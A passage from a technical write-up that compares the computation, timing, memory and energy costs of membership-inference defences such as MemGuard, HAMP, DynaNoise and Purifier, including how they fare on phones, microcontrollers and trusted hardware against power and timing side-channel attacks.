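The number of steps also varies from record to record. In the worked example, a record with logits (3, 0.5, 0) takes 327 steps in total, while one with logits (10, 0.5, 0) takes about 430 because it starts further from the boundary. An attacker who can time the answers precisely might use this difference to estimate how confident the model was before the noise was added. The owner can prevent this by delaying answers so that they all take the same time, but then every query takes as long as the slowest.

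### Comparing the search with the model

The search never runs the target model, so the extra computation doesn't depend on that model's size. The number of classes has a modest effect, because it changes only the classifier's first layer. Going from 10 classes to 100 raises the computation in the failing round from 26.1 to 39.8 million MACs.

If M is the number of MACs in the target model and D the number in the search, MemGuard multiplies the work per query by

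1 + D/M

Jia and colleagues give the layer sizes of their three target models, which is enough to work out M for each. The table adds a made-up network that might be small enough for a microcontroller. This network classifies 32 × 32 colour images into 10 classes, using three convolutional layers with 8, 16 and 32 filters of size 3 × 3, each followed by a step that halves the image's width and height.

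| Target model | Classes | Model (million MACs) | Failing round (million MACs) | Search relative to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 10 | 0.8 | 26.1 | 32 times |
| Location | 30 | 1.1 | 29.1 | 25 times |
| Texas | 100 | 7.0 | 39.8 | 5.7 times |
| CH-MNIST | 8 | 56.4 | 25.8 | 0.46 times |

(The CH-MNIST figure assumes greyscale images.)

So the same search can be a modest addition or almost the entire workload, depending on the size of the model. For a 10-class model, the search and inference take equal computation when inference needs about 26 million MACs. Below that, the search takes more computation than inference. The relative increase is largest for the smallest models, which is a drawback for constrained devices.

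HAMP's output step classifies a random input as well as the real one, so it roughly doubles the computation whatever the model's size. On the small image network, the extra pass takes 0.8 million MACs, compared with MemGuard's 26.1 million. On CH-MNIST, it takes 56.4 million, so by this count HAMP's output step adds more than twice as much computation as MemGuard.

### Measured running times

Forough and Haddadi timed six defences on a machine with an NVIDIA RTX 5000, a workstation graphics processor. The training column includes the time to train any extra models a defence needs, such as MemGuard's defence classifier.

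| Defence | Milliseconds per record | Relative to no defence | Training, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 1 | 1 |
| MemGuard | 28.1 | 198.8 | 1.66 |
| HAMP | 0.282 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| DynaNoise | 0.143 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| SELENA | 0.141 | 1.0 | 2.61 |
| RelaxLoss | 0.141 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial regularisation | 0.141 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

HAMP's factor of two is the expected result of an extra pass through the model. DynaNoise adds only a random draw and a second softmax, and this extra computation is hardly measurable.

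MemGuard's factor of 198.8 is harder to interpret because it depends on which model was timed and how many records were processed at once, and Forough and Haddadi don't report either. The extra time, 28 milliseconds per record, is more informative. If MemGuard's search did about 26 million MACs in that time, it ran at just under a billion MACs per second, whereas a workstation graphics processor can do trillions.

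The likely explanation is overhead. Each step consists of many tiny operations that the software must start one by one, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish. A graphics processor is fast when it can do thousands of calculations in parallel, but a classifier with 43,584 weights gives it very little work at once. A server could reduce the time per record by searching for the noise of many records together, but a device with one user usually has only one record to process.

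For this reason, I would expect the factor of 198.8 to be wrong in either direction on other hardware.

On a simple processor with little start-up overhead, the time should follow the MAC count more closely, so the ratio should be closer to 1 + D/M.

Xu and colleagues timed MemGuard on a different graphics processor, an RTX 2080 Ti. Their figures are for a whole batch of records, so only the ratios are comparable.

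| Dataset | No defence (seconds per batch) | MemGuard (seconds per batch) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.002 | 1.8 | 900 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.017 | 1.7 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.017 | 1.7 | 100 |

MemGuard adds almost the same time in all three cases, and the ratio changes because the baseline does. The baseline is longer for the image models mainly because it includes loading the images, which Xu and colleagues say takes up most of the 0.017 seconds. Compared with the image models' computation alone, the slowdown must be well above 100 times.

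The equal times for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are another sign that arithmetic isn't the bottleneck. With ten times as many classes, the classifier's input layer has ten times as much work to do, yet the search took no longer. (The version of MemGuard in these tests used a defence classifier that also takes the record's class as input, so the MAC counts above don't apply to it exactly.)

### Problems with the published figures

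Forough and Haddadi give the computational complexity of MemGuard's search as O(T·ℓ), where T is the number of steps and ℓ the number of classes. This leaves out the defence classifier, which accounts for nearly all the computation. With 299 steps and 10 classes, T·ℓ is 2,990, while the MAC count above is 26 million. The formula is also misleading about growth for realistic numbers of classes. Going from 10 to 100 classes multiplies T·ℓ by ten but raises the MAC count by only 53%. The formula is defensible as a description of growth if the classifier's hidden layers stay the same size and the number of classes becomes very large.

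Their own measurements don't fit the formula either. They give DynaNoise's cost as O(ℓ), which suggests that MemGuard should add about 300 times as much work, but in their timings it added about 15,000 times as much time. A better formula for MemGuard is O(T·(C + ℓ)), where C is the computation for one pass through the defence classifier.

The same table wrongly lists HAMP as needing no retraining. HAMP trains the model on soft labels, so it does need retraining, as the paper's text states. The training figure of 1.0 means that a HAMP training run takes about as long as an ordinary one, and an owner with a finished model still has to do that run.

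The figure of 1.0 for adversarial regularisation is also doubtful. The method updates an attack model alongside the classifier, and Forough and Haddadi's own formula includes a term for this. Xu and colleagues found that training took 54.7 times the normal amount of computation on Texas and about 3 times on the two CIFAR datasets. The Texas model is so quick to train that the attack model probably accounts for most of the total.

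In the paper that proposed NeuGuard, training with the defence took 7.5 times as long as normal training on Texas and 2.6 to 2.7 times as long on the image datasets. NeuGuard added no time per query on Texas, but answers took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long on the image models, where it also amplifies some of the network's internal features at every query.

The figure of 1.66 for MemGuard's training comes from its defence classifier. Counting MACs gives a much smaller figure for the models in the original tests, where training this classifier adds about 17% to the work of training the target model on Location, 4% on Texas and 0.2% on CH-MNIST. Small operations are inefficient on a graphics processor during training too, which may explain the difference.

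### When retraining becomes cheaper

A training-time defence costs a fixed amount, while MemGuard's cost keeps growing with use. The number of queries at which they break even is

N = (R − S) / q

where R is the extra training cost of the training-time defence, S is the cost of training MemGuard's defence classifier, and q is the extra cost that MemGuard adds to each query compared with the alternative.

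R depends on whether the owner has already trained the model. If not, R is only the difference in computation between defended and ordinary training. If so, R is the computation for the whole new training run.

Suppose ordinary training takes 1.8 hours, the time Tang and colleagues measured for CIFAR-100. With Forough and Haddadi's figures, S is 0.66 × 1.8 hours and q is about 28 milliseconds. SELENA appears twice in the table because the two teams' figures for its training time differ.

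| Alternative to MemGuard | Break-even, model not yet trained | Break-even, model already trained |
|---|---|---|
| RelaxLoss or HAMP | From the first query | 79,000 queries |
| SELENA at 2.61 times | 220,000 queries | 450,000 queries |
| SELENA at 16.4 times | 3.4 million queries | 3.7 million queries |

These figures combine measurements from different machines and models, so they are accurate only to an order of magnitude. A service that answers ten queries per second would reach even the largest figure in just over four days. A hospital tool that answers 1,000 queries a day would take 79 days to reach the smallest figure for a finished model and about ten years to reach the largest.

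For a new model, RelaxLoss and HAMP take less total computation than MemGuard from the first query, because they add almost nothing to training, whereas MemGuard still needs its defence classifier. The same column applies to an owner who regularly retrains on new data anyway. MemGuard needs a new defence classifier after each update, since the model's confidence vectors will have changed, so the relevant query count is the number of queries between updates.

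The break-even point can also be worked out in MACs, which avoids the quirks of graphics processors. Training takes about 3 × M MACs for each record in each pass over the data. The Location model trains on 1,000 records for 200 passes, so a full retraining run takes

3 × 1.15 million × 1,000 × 200 ≈ 690 billion MACs

After subtracting the computation used to train MemGuard's defence classifier, this equals the computation for about 20,000 protected answers, compared with about 1.0 million for Texas and 2.6 million for CH-MNIST. These figures apply to a model that is already trained and to a defence such as RelaxLoss, which needs about as much computation as ordinary training and adds none to each query.

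A sensor that classifies one reading per second would pass 20,000 queries in under six hours. If 10,000 phones each ran the CH-MNIST model ten times a day, they would together reach 2.6 million queries in 26 days.

Counting every multiply-accumulate operation equally makes MemGuard look more suitable for small devices than it is, because retraining happens once, on the owner's server, while the noise search runs on the user's device and drains its battery.

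## What changes when the defence runs on the device

A phone or single-board computer can probably run MemGuard's search in a fraction of a second. A microcontroller needs seconds, and the search can take hundreds of times as much computation as running the model it protects. A bigger difficulty is that the device contains the whole model, so anyone who copies the model can run it without the noise.

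The figures for memory, time and energy below are estimates. Xu and colleagues timed MemGuard only on graphics processors, as did Forough and Haddadi, and the studies of small devices in this section did not run it. Duddu and colleagues, who compared defences for embedded systems, left it out because Song and Mittal had found it ineffective against confidence attacks. That reason is weaker than it seems, because Song and Mittal's attack needed to know the correct class, whereas the attack Duddu and colleagues used reads only the highest confidence, which MemGuard disguises better.

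### Memory

The standard defence classifier for 10 classes has about 44,000 parameters, which take up 176 kB as 32-bit numbers. They can stay in flash, where a typical microcontroller has room for them.

Smaller chips may not have enough storage for the classifier. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) ran networks on two microcontrollers in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*. The STM32F3 has 256 KB of flash and 40 KB of RAM, and the 8-bit XMEGA has 128 KB of flash and 8 KB of RAM. The classifier would fill two thirds of the STM32F3's flash and would not fit on the XMEGA. Storing each parameter in 8 bits reduces the classifier to 44 kB, which fits in the flash of both chips.

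The defence classifier can be as large as the model it protects. Sanjaya and Mishra's fully connected network, which sorts 16 × 16 images into ten classes, has 43,328 weights, almost exactly as many as the defence classifier. The small image network in the earlier operation count has only about 11,000.

RAM is less of a problem if the program reads the weights directly from flash. One pass through the classifier produces about 450 intermediate values, or 1.8 kB, and the gradient needs roughly as much again. A library that copies all the weights into RAM would need 176 kB of it, more than a typical microcontroller has.

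### Time per answer

Converting the operation count into seconds requires assuming a speed for each processor. The STM32F3 runs at 72 MHz. For each multiply-accumulate it has to fetch a weight, fetch the value to multiply it by, and do the arithmetic, so five clock cycles is a reasonable guess. The XMEGA runs at 32 MHz and does floating-point arithmetic in software, so each multiply-accumulate might take 200 cycles. For the Raspberry Pi 3B+, the estimate assumes that one core performs a billion operations per second. Any of these guesses could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

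| Device | Assumed speed | One step of the search | Failing round of 299 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMEGA | 200 cycles per operation | 0.54 s | 163 s |
| STM32F3 | 5 cycles per operation | 6 ms | 1.8 s |
| Raspberry Pi 3B+ | 1 billion operations per second | 0.09 ms | 26 ms |

At the same speed, the STM32F3 would run Sanjaya and Mishra's fully connected network in 3 milliseconds, so MemGuard would make each answer about 600 times slower. That may be acceptable for a device that responds to a button press, but it is too slow for a sensor that has to classify a reading every second, because the search for one reading would still be running when the next arrived.

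On the Raspberry Pi, software overhead may take more time than the arithmetic. If a general-purpose framework adds one millisecond to each step, the failing round takes 0.33 seconds instead of 0.026. Measurements of ordinary inference on this board suggest that such overheads can be large. In *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks*, Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues (2024) timed four unprotected networks on it. The largest took up 50 times as much memory as the smallest, yet all four needed between 4.0 and 4.7 seconds per image.

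### Energy and battery life

Counting operations can misrepresent energy use because, as Duddu and colleagues point out, a processor uses more energy to read and write memory than to do the multiplications. Each step of MemGuard's search uses every weight once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, so 299 steps read about 104 MB, whereas Sanjaya and Mishra's network, with its 8-bit weights, reads 43 kB per answer.

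Convolutional networks do more operations for each weight they read from memory because they apply the same weight at many positions in the image. The small image network does about 74 operations per weight, while the defence classifier does one. The search took 32 times as many operations as the image network, but it could use more than 32 times the energy because it reads more weights per operation.

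Suppose a wearable monitor classifies one reading per minute on an STM32F3 and draws 100 milliwatts, including memory, while it computes. A small 100 mAh battery at 3.7 volts holds about 1,330 joules.

| | Energy per reading | Energy per day | Battery life from this use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 0.3 mJ | 0.43 J | 8 years |
| MemGuard's search | 181 mJ | 261 J | 5 days |

In practice the sensor and the radio would drain the battery long before eight years, so the network's consumption hardly matters, but the search for noise could easily become the largest drain on the device. Faster code would help, but even at two cycles per operation the battery would last less than two weeks.

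A phone has far more energy to spare. If the search draws an extra 2 watts for 26 milliseconds, a phone with a 15 watt-hour battery can protect about 10,000 answers on 1% of its charge. With the framework overhead above, it could still protect more than 800, so somebody who uses a medical app ten times a day would not notice the drain on the battery.

### Software without gradients

Phase I needs the gradient of its loss at every step, and the software on the device may not be able to compute it. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, note that many mobile frameworks, including TensorFlow Lite, compile a model into a form that can run only the forward pass.

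The defence classifier is simple enough that a developer can write the gradient computation by hand in a few dozen lines of code. The code multiplies by the transposed weight matrices and sets the inactive neurons to zero. The developer could instead estimate the gradient by changing each logit slightly in turn and measuring how the loss changes, which requires only forward passes. With 10 classes, this takes 11 passes per step, compared with the equivalent of two for the handwritten gradient. The failing round would then take 143 million operations, or about 10 seconds on the STM32F3.

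Running models in 8-bit arithmetic causes another problem, because rounding turns the classifier's smooth output into a step function. The gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere, so small changes to the logits may leave the loss unchanged. Storing the classifier's weights in 8 bits but doing the calculations in floating point avoids this and keeps the memory saving, at the expense of some speed.

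The target model's output may also be coarse. If the model returns only probabilities, the program can recover usable logits by taking logarithms, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax. This fails for any class whose probability the model has rounded to zero. Rounding the altered vector can also create a tie for first place, which could break MemGuard's guarantee that the label never changes, so the program should check the label after rounding. The owner should also train the defence classifier on the 8-bit model's answers, because those are the answers the defence will have to disguise.

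### An attacker who holds the device

MemGuard assumes that the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. This is realistic for a model on a company's server. On a phone, the attacker may be the phone's owner, a thief or another app, and may be able to read the model file.

Copying a model from an app is often easy. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. A tool called DeMistify reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, even though some developers had used encryption or scrambled code. Another tool, REOM, converted 93% of 244 TensorFlow Lite models back into a form that allows gradients to be computed. An inference-only format may therefore hinder the defender more than the attacker.

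With MemGuard, a copy of the weights gives the attacker the true confidence vector for any record, without the added noise. The usual argument that access to the weights matters little therefore does not apply here. Duddu and colleagues consider only attackers who see the model's answers, because earlier theory and experiments found that seeing the weights does not necessarily make attacks more accurate. The results from Yang and colleagues are consistent with this, but they come from three undefended networks, whose outputs had no added noise. On those networks, attacks that used gradients from inside the model were between 77.9% and 88.0% accurate, and attacks that used only the outputs were between 87.4% and 94.4% accurate.

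Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT*, make the general point that altering predictions does not protect a model's parameters or its intermediate values. Any secret used to seed MemGuard's random draws is also on the device, and an attacker who finds it can work out the draw for each record.

Microcontrollers are somewhat better protected than apps, since many have a setting that blocks outsiders from reading their flash. According to an earlier survey of microcontroller security, summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, such hardware locks are practical on these chips. An owner who relies on MemGuard on a microcontroller should at least turn the lock on.

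### What isolated hardware can restore

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that runs code and holds data that the rest of the device cannot access. The most common kind on small devices is Arm TrustZone, which divides the chip into a secure side and a normal side. Even an attacker who controls the normal side's operating system should be unable to read the secure side's memory.

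MemGuard's assumption holds again if the true confidence vector never leaves the secure side. The final layers of the model, the defence classifier, the search and the random draw must all run there, and the normal side must receive only the final output. Penetralium is the closest published design in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues. It runs the sensitive parts of a model in an Intel enclave and slightly alters the probabilities before releasing them.

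The defence would fit easily in the device's secure memory. OP-TEE, a popular operating system for the secure side, allows programs at most 16 MB of heap memory and 2 MB of stack, according to Yang and colleagues, and the defence classifier needs about 1% of that heap. The target model is much harder to fit. An image network called VGG-16 needs about 923 MB at its peak, and an earlier system, DarkneTZ, could fit only the last layer of a smaller, related network.

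Yang and colleagues therefore put only the last three layers on the secure side of a Raspberry Pi 3B+ and split each convolution into pieces small enough to fit in the available memory. They also encrypted the file that describes the network's design and stored the weights as 8-bit numbers. They chose the last layer's rounding scale to mislead a simulated attack. The table shows the results for classifiers of CIFAR-100 photographs. In the output-based attack, the attacker's shadow model has the same design as the target.

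| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attack, unprotected | 88.0% | 77.9% | 85.0% |
| Gradient-based attack, protected | 59.2% | 66.9% | 49.7% |
| Output-based attack, unprotected | 87.7% | 87.4% | 94.4% |
| Output-based attack, protected | 69.9% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| Seconds per image, unprotected | 4.65 | 4.65 | 4.19 |
| Seconds per image, secure side, 32-bit | 13.06 | 11.41 | 5.30 |
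| Seconds per image, secure side, 8-bit | 6.62 | 5.80 | 2.27 |

Isolation worked well against attacks that need gradients, with reductions of 11 to 35 points. It can't do much about outputs that the device returns anyway, where the reductions were 17.8, 2.9 and 5.5 points. Yang and colleagues give larger figures of 18.5, 13.4 and 29.6 points because they assume that the attacker no longer knows the network's design and has to use a different kind of shadow model. That assumption is doubtful because their system decrypts the design file on the secure side but then places it in memory shared with the application, where an attacker who controls the normal side might be able to read it.

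Because the results against output-based attacks are weak, noise like MemGuard's could still help on the secure side. The time needed to compute the noise would not be the obstacle on this board, where the networks already take seconds per image.

Splitting the model, however, creates a problem for the random draws. If the early layers run on the normal side, the secure side receives only the values those layers pass on, not the original record. The attacker can change these values slightly to get a new draw each time, without having to find an input that produces them. Letting the normal side compute the hash would be worse, because the attacker could then choose the draw.

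*SelTZ* (2024) saves secure memory by protecting selected weights within each layer rather than whole layers. The normal side computes part of each result, and the secure side completes it. In experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this reduced the success of membership attacks from over 90% to about 50%. It ran up to 7.3 times faster than whole-layer protection and used up to 71% less memory. This could leave more room for the rest of the model. However, an app that receives the final probabilities can still pass them to an attacker.

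Isolated hardware has its own weaknesses. Zaman and colleagues list the need to trust the manufacturer and the risk of attacks that observe the hardware's behaviour. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, TrustZone also leaves data unencrypted in the main memory chips, so someone who can physically read those chips may get around it. Only newer microcontrollers offer this protection, and the STM32F3's processor does not have it.

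### What power use reveals

An attacker may not need the network's output, since Sanjaya and Mishra showed that the electrical power a microcontroller draws while running a network can reveal membership. The attacker needs physical access to the device, an identical device to practise on, and knowledge of the network's design and the record's correct class. The attacker trains shadow models, records the practice device's power use as it processes members and non-members, and trains an attack classifier on the recordings.

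The table gives the results for their fully connected network on the STM32F3. Each score is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Images | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, new | Power attack | Attack on confidences | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100.0% | 92.2% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
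| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Photographs (CINIC-10) | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The power attack performed almost as well as the attack that uses the full confidence vector. It beat the label-only attack in 11 of 16 comparisons across both microcontrollers and two types of network.

But the power attack scores highest on models that nobody would deploy. The CINIC-10 network classified only 19% of new images correctly, so an attacker who just checked whether it had classified a record correctly would be right 87% of the time, compared with 83% for the power attack. When Sanjaya and Mishra kept only correctly classified images, the power attack's score fell from 0.91 to 0.69. On handwritten digits, training with 5,000 images instead of 2,000 reduced the score from 0.62 to 0.57.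 At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 20% of members on CINIC-10 and 1.4% on the digits.

MemGuard can't remove this leak, because it changes the answer after the network has done the computation that the attacker measures. It might even make the leak worse, because its search for noise starts from the true confidence vector and processes it hundreds of times, which gives the attacker a much longer recording. A trusted execution environment doesn't prevent the measurement either, since the secure side draws power from the same supply.

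The attack requires physical access, which makes it irrelevant for many owners. Access is easier to get to a wearable monitor that a patient takes home than to a machine in a locked room. Phones may also be exposed through apps. Sanjaya and Mishra describe an earlier attack on mobile AI agents in which an ordinary app read the phone's energy use through standard Android interfaces, although that attacker also had to contribute samples to the training data.

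### What running time reveals

Some networks save energy on easy inputs by stopping at the first of several exits where the prediction is confident enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, found that members tend to leave early and non-members late. When the attacker also knew which exit each input took, the accuracy of an attack on one CIFAR-100 network rose from 68.0% to 76.8%.

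An attacker can infer the exit from timing without seeing it, because later exits take longer. By averaging ten timings per input, Li and colleagues identified the exit almost perfectly when each network had a graphics processor to itself. When four networks shared each processor, accuracy ranged from 71% to over 99%. They used powerful data-centre processors, so accuracy may differ on a small device.

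MemGuard's search also takes a variable number of steps. Li and colleagues did not test this search, so the rest of this paragraph is reasoning from the algorithm. The 327 steps in the earlier worked example were two successful rounds of 14 steps each and a failed round of 299. An attacker who can estimate the total can subtract 299, divide by two and conclude that the record started about 14 steps from the boundary between "member" and "non-member".

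The distance depends heavily on which side the record started on. With the toy classifier from that example, a record on the non-member side is never more than about nine steps away, because the top probability of three classes can't fall below one third. A record on the member side can be 60 or more steps away. A long search would therefore suggest that the record started on the member side, even if the answer itself is perfectly disguised. The inference would be less exact with real classifiers, because their boundaries are more complicated and the number of successful rounds varies.

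How many timings the attacker needs depends on the noise in the measurements. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δt the difference between two running times, the test that Li and colleagues use to tell them apart with 95% confidence requires

N ≥ 2 · (1.96 · σ / Δt)²

queries for each record. Take the record from the worked example and the more confident one that needs about 430 steps. On the Raspberry Pi, the difference of 103 steps lasts about 9 milliseconds. With network noise of 50 milliseconds, the attacker would need about 240 queries per record. On the STM32F3, the same difference lasts 0.6 seconds and a single query is enough. The slower the device, the easier it is to read the number of steps from outside.

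One-time randomness doesn't help, because it fixes the answer and not the time. An attacker can repeat the same query and average the timings.

Li and colleagues propose TimeGuard, a defence that delays each answer. The simplest version always waits for the longest possible time. A faster version adds a random delay that is fixed for each input, like MemGuard's one-time randomness, and would share MemGuard's weakness against slightly altered records.

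For MemGuard, a fixed schedule would be safer. The program could always run three rounds of 299 steps and keep the best result, which would take about 5.4 seconds on the STM32F3 and use three times the energy of a single failing round. Letting the processor finish early and sleep until a fixed deadline would save the extra energy, but anyone measuring the power supply could see when the work stopped.

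### What reviewers consider feasible

In a 2026 review, Zaman and colleagues rule out homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, for typical microcontrollers because it needs too much memory and energy. They regard methods that add calibrated noise as well suited to small devices because these need little computation. That is true of a method that draws a random number and adds it, but not of MemGuard, which has to search for its noise.

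Tsiatsikas and colleagues warn that differential privacy may also be impractical on constrained hardware. Their warning can only apply to methods that add noise on the device, because a model trained with DP-SGD runs exactly like any other once training has finished.

Their survey of 44 defences also shows that little work exists on the smallest devices. About two thirds of the defences mainly protect the model as intellectual property, and only ten address the privacy of data. Just two are specifically for machine learning on microcontrollers, and both guard against tampering. Many of the others depend on a trusted execution environment, so they suit phones better than the simplest sensors.

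Zaman and colleagues add that researchers usually test privacy methods on standard image collections and powerful graphics processors, so the results may not hold for microcontrollers or real sensor data. Someone planning to use MemGuard on a device should therefore time a prototype on that device, with the 8-bit model and the intended software, before tuning the distortion budget.

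## Cheaper protections for small devices

A small device can run a shorter version of MemGuard's search. In one set of tests, a tenth as many steps gave about the same protection. Returning only the predicted label leaks no more than MemGuard does and needs no extra computation, and a well-chosen small network can leak less than a large one. Other alternatives also need little computation, but several of them fail against an attacker who knows how they work, or need data that shouldn't be on the device.

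### Shortening the search

Most of MemGuard's steps are spent on the last round of its search, which fails. A program can skip that round by stopping at the first success. In the worked example with the drug-response model, this cuts the search from 327 steps to 14 and finds the same noise. With a real defence classifier, later rounds may find smaller noise, so stopping early usually means more distortion, and Phase II then adds the noise less often.

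Stopping early also makes the running time more revealing, because the number of steps now directly reflects the distance to the boundary. In *SIGuard*, Wang, Liu and colleagues adapted MemGuard to run on encrypted data and counted the steps for members and non-members. On the Texas hospital records, no member needed more than 160 steps, so a long search pointed to a non-member, whereas with the toy classifier it pointed to a member. Which of the two a long search indicates depends on the model, but an attacker can learn this from shadow models.

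Wang and colleagues close this leak by running the same number of steps for every query. The number has to be small because every record now runs the maximum. MemGuard's released code allows six rounds of 300 steps, and they reduced this to three rounds of 10 by making each step longer. On CIFAR-10, 19 steps of length 0.4 protected better than 300 steps of length 0.1.

The table uses the earlier estimates for the standard defence classifier with 10 classes and the STM32F3 microcontroller.

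| Version of the search | Steps | Million MACs | Time on the STM32F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released code, upper limit | 1,800 | 157 | 10.9 s |
| One failing round | 299 | 26.1 | 1.8 s |
| Three fixed rounds of 10 | 30 | 2.6 | 0.18 s |
| First success, worked example | 14 | 1.2 | 0.08 s |

With 30 steps per reading, the search alone would drain the wearable monitor's battery in about 51 days instead of five. The search would still take about three times as much computation as the small image network.

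Shortening the search barely weakened the protection against LiRA. Each score below is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member.

| Dataset | No defence | MemGuard | Shortened search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.646 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.713 | 0.727 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.789 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Location | 0.963 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
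| Texas | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.814 |

So the missing steps weren't contributing much, but neither version protects Location or Texas well. The other attack results need some care, partly because Wang and colleagues chose the step length by testing against an attack classifier. That classifier's accuracy fell to 50.3% on CIFAR-10, while an attack using the confidence in the correct class fell only from 58.4% to 57.4%. LiRA's accuracy on the same dataset fell to 44.1%, but an attacker who reversed every verdict would be right 55.9% of the time. On Location, three attacks scored exactly 50.00%, which is as suspect as HAMP's identical scores, and the correctness attack would still work there.

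Longer steps cross the boundary sooner but overshoot it by more. In the worked example, a step length of 0.4 reaches the far side in four steps instead of 14, but the top probability drops to 0.51 instead of 0.57 and the distortion rises from 0.63 to 0.75. With ε = 0.3, the user would then receive the true vector 60% of the time instead of 52%.

Ten steps of 0.4 cover a distance of only 4 in logit space, but the very confident record with logits (10, 0.5, 0) needs more than 6, so it would get no noise, although it looks more like a member than any other record in the example. A fixed-length search also keeps stepping back and forth across the boundary once it gets there, and the published procedure accepts the noise only if the last step ends on the far side. In the toy example, a round of 19 steps would fail because it ends on the near side, while a round of 10 ends on the far side. Saving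 the best vector that has crossed the boundary avoids this problem.

Caching answers helps only if the same inputs recur, and a sensor's readings rarely repeat exactly. One stored answer for a 10-class model takes about 50 bytes with its hash, so 20 KB of spare memory would hold about 400. An attacker could also infer from an unusually fast answer that somebody had already asked about that record. Storing noise by rounded confidence vector may work better, because Phase I uses nothing else about the record. The program would have to check that the stored noise still preserves the label.

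### Replacing the search with a trained network

If the noise depends only on the confidence vector, a network can learn to produce altered vectors directly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Purifier*, do this with a network they call a confidence reformer. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who protected networks on a Raspberry Pi.) The reformer compresses the confidence vector into a few numbers, adds Gaussian noise to them and rebuilds a full vector, using the predicted class as an additional input. Its training loss is

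reconstruction error + λ · (cross-entropy with the predicted label)

where λ sets how strongly training favours keeping the label. The training data consists only of non-members' vectors, so the reformer learns to produce vectors of that kind and gives members' answers the same look.

The second part, the label swapper, deals with the signal that MemGuard leaves in place. The model classifies its training records more accurately than new ones, so the swapper deliberately gives some training records the wrong label. The share is

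(training accuracy − test accuracy) / training accuracy

which is 15.6% for their shopping model. The owner picks these records once and stores the model's confidence vector for each. When a query produces a vector close to a stored one, the swapper returns the second most likely class.

The table compares Purifier with MemGuard and a model that returns only labels. The attack classifier also takes the record's class as input. BlindMI is a statistical attack that compares groups of answers.

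| | No defence | MemGuard | Purifier | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: accuracy on new records | 84.4% | 84.4% | 83.2% | 84.4% |
| Shopping: attack classifier | 70.4% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| Shopping: BlindMI | 69.8% | 61.4% | 51.0% | 57.7% |
| Shopping: correctness attack | 57.8% | 57.8% | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| Faces: accuracy on new records | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Faces: attack classifier | 69.3% | 62.5% | 51.6% | 57.9% |
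| Faces: BlindMI | 62.6% | 62.7% | 50.0% | 61.2% |
| Faces: correctness attack | 61.2% | 61.2% | 50.0% | 61.2% |

In tests on graphics processors, Purifier took 18 times as long per answer as the model alone, and MemGuard took more than 7,000 times as long. Purifier's reformer also suits small devices because it needs no gradients, so it runs in software that can only do forward passes, and it takes the same number of operations for every record. A reformer with the same hidden layers as the standard defence classifier would need about 44,000 MACs for 10 classes, which would take 3 milliseconds on the STM32F3.

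The label swapper is much less suitable. With 20,000 training records and 100 classes, a 15.6% share is about 3,100 stored vectors. These take up 1.25 MB, more than the flash memory of a typical microcontroller. Storing them is also a privacy risk, because an attacker who copies them from the device can run the model on a patient's record and look for the result in the list. A match is close to proof that the patient was in the training data.

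It is also easy to get around. Yang and colleagues report that the swapper accurately recognises face images with changes smaller than 10⁻¹⁰, but if brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a single brightness level is tens of millions of times larger. An attack that measures the distance to the boundary between classes still scored 0.62 on the faces, down from 0.77 without the defence. The wrong labels go to the people who contributed their data. On a model as overfitted as the Texas one in MemGuard's original tests, the formula would mislabel 48% of them, which would be unacceptable in a medical device.

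An owner could use the reformer alone, though the labels would then leak as much as they do under MemGuard. The reformer's random noise should come from a seed based on the record, so that an attacker can't average it away by repeating a query.

### Adding random noise

DynaNoise, the method that Forough and Haddadi propose, doesn't need a trained network. It first measures how certain the model is:

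R = 1 − H(p) / log k

Here H(p) is the entropy of the confidence vector and k is the number of classes, so R is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty. DynaNoise then adds independent Gaussian noise to each logit, with variance

σ² = σ₀² · (1 + λR)

where σ₀² is the basic variance and λ sets how much more noise a confident answer gets. Finally, it divides the noisy logits by a temperature T greater than 1 and applies the softmax function, which flattens the answer.

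For the example record with logits (3, 0.5, 0), R is about 0.60. With λ = 2, the noise would have 2.2 times the basic variance. A temperature of 2 would lower the top probability from 0.88 to 0.66 even without noise. These steps take a few hundred simple operations for a 10-class model and added about 1% to the time per answer in the reported tests.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, DynaNoise held LiRA's success to 53.4% and an attack classifier's accuracy to 50.5%, and lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point. It was less effective on ImageNet-10, where LiRA's success fell only from 57.2% to 56.0% and a loss-threshold attack's from 60.0% to 59.4%.

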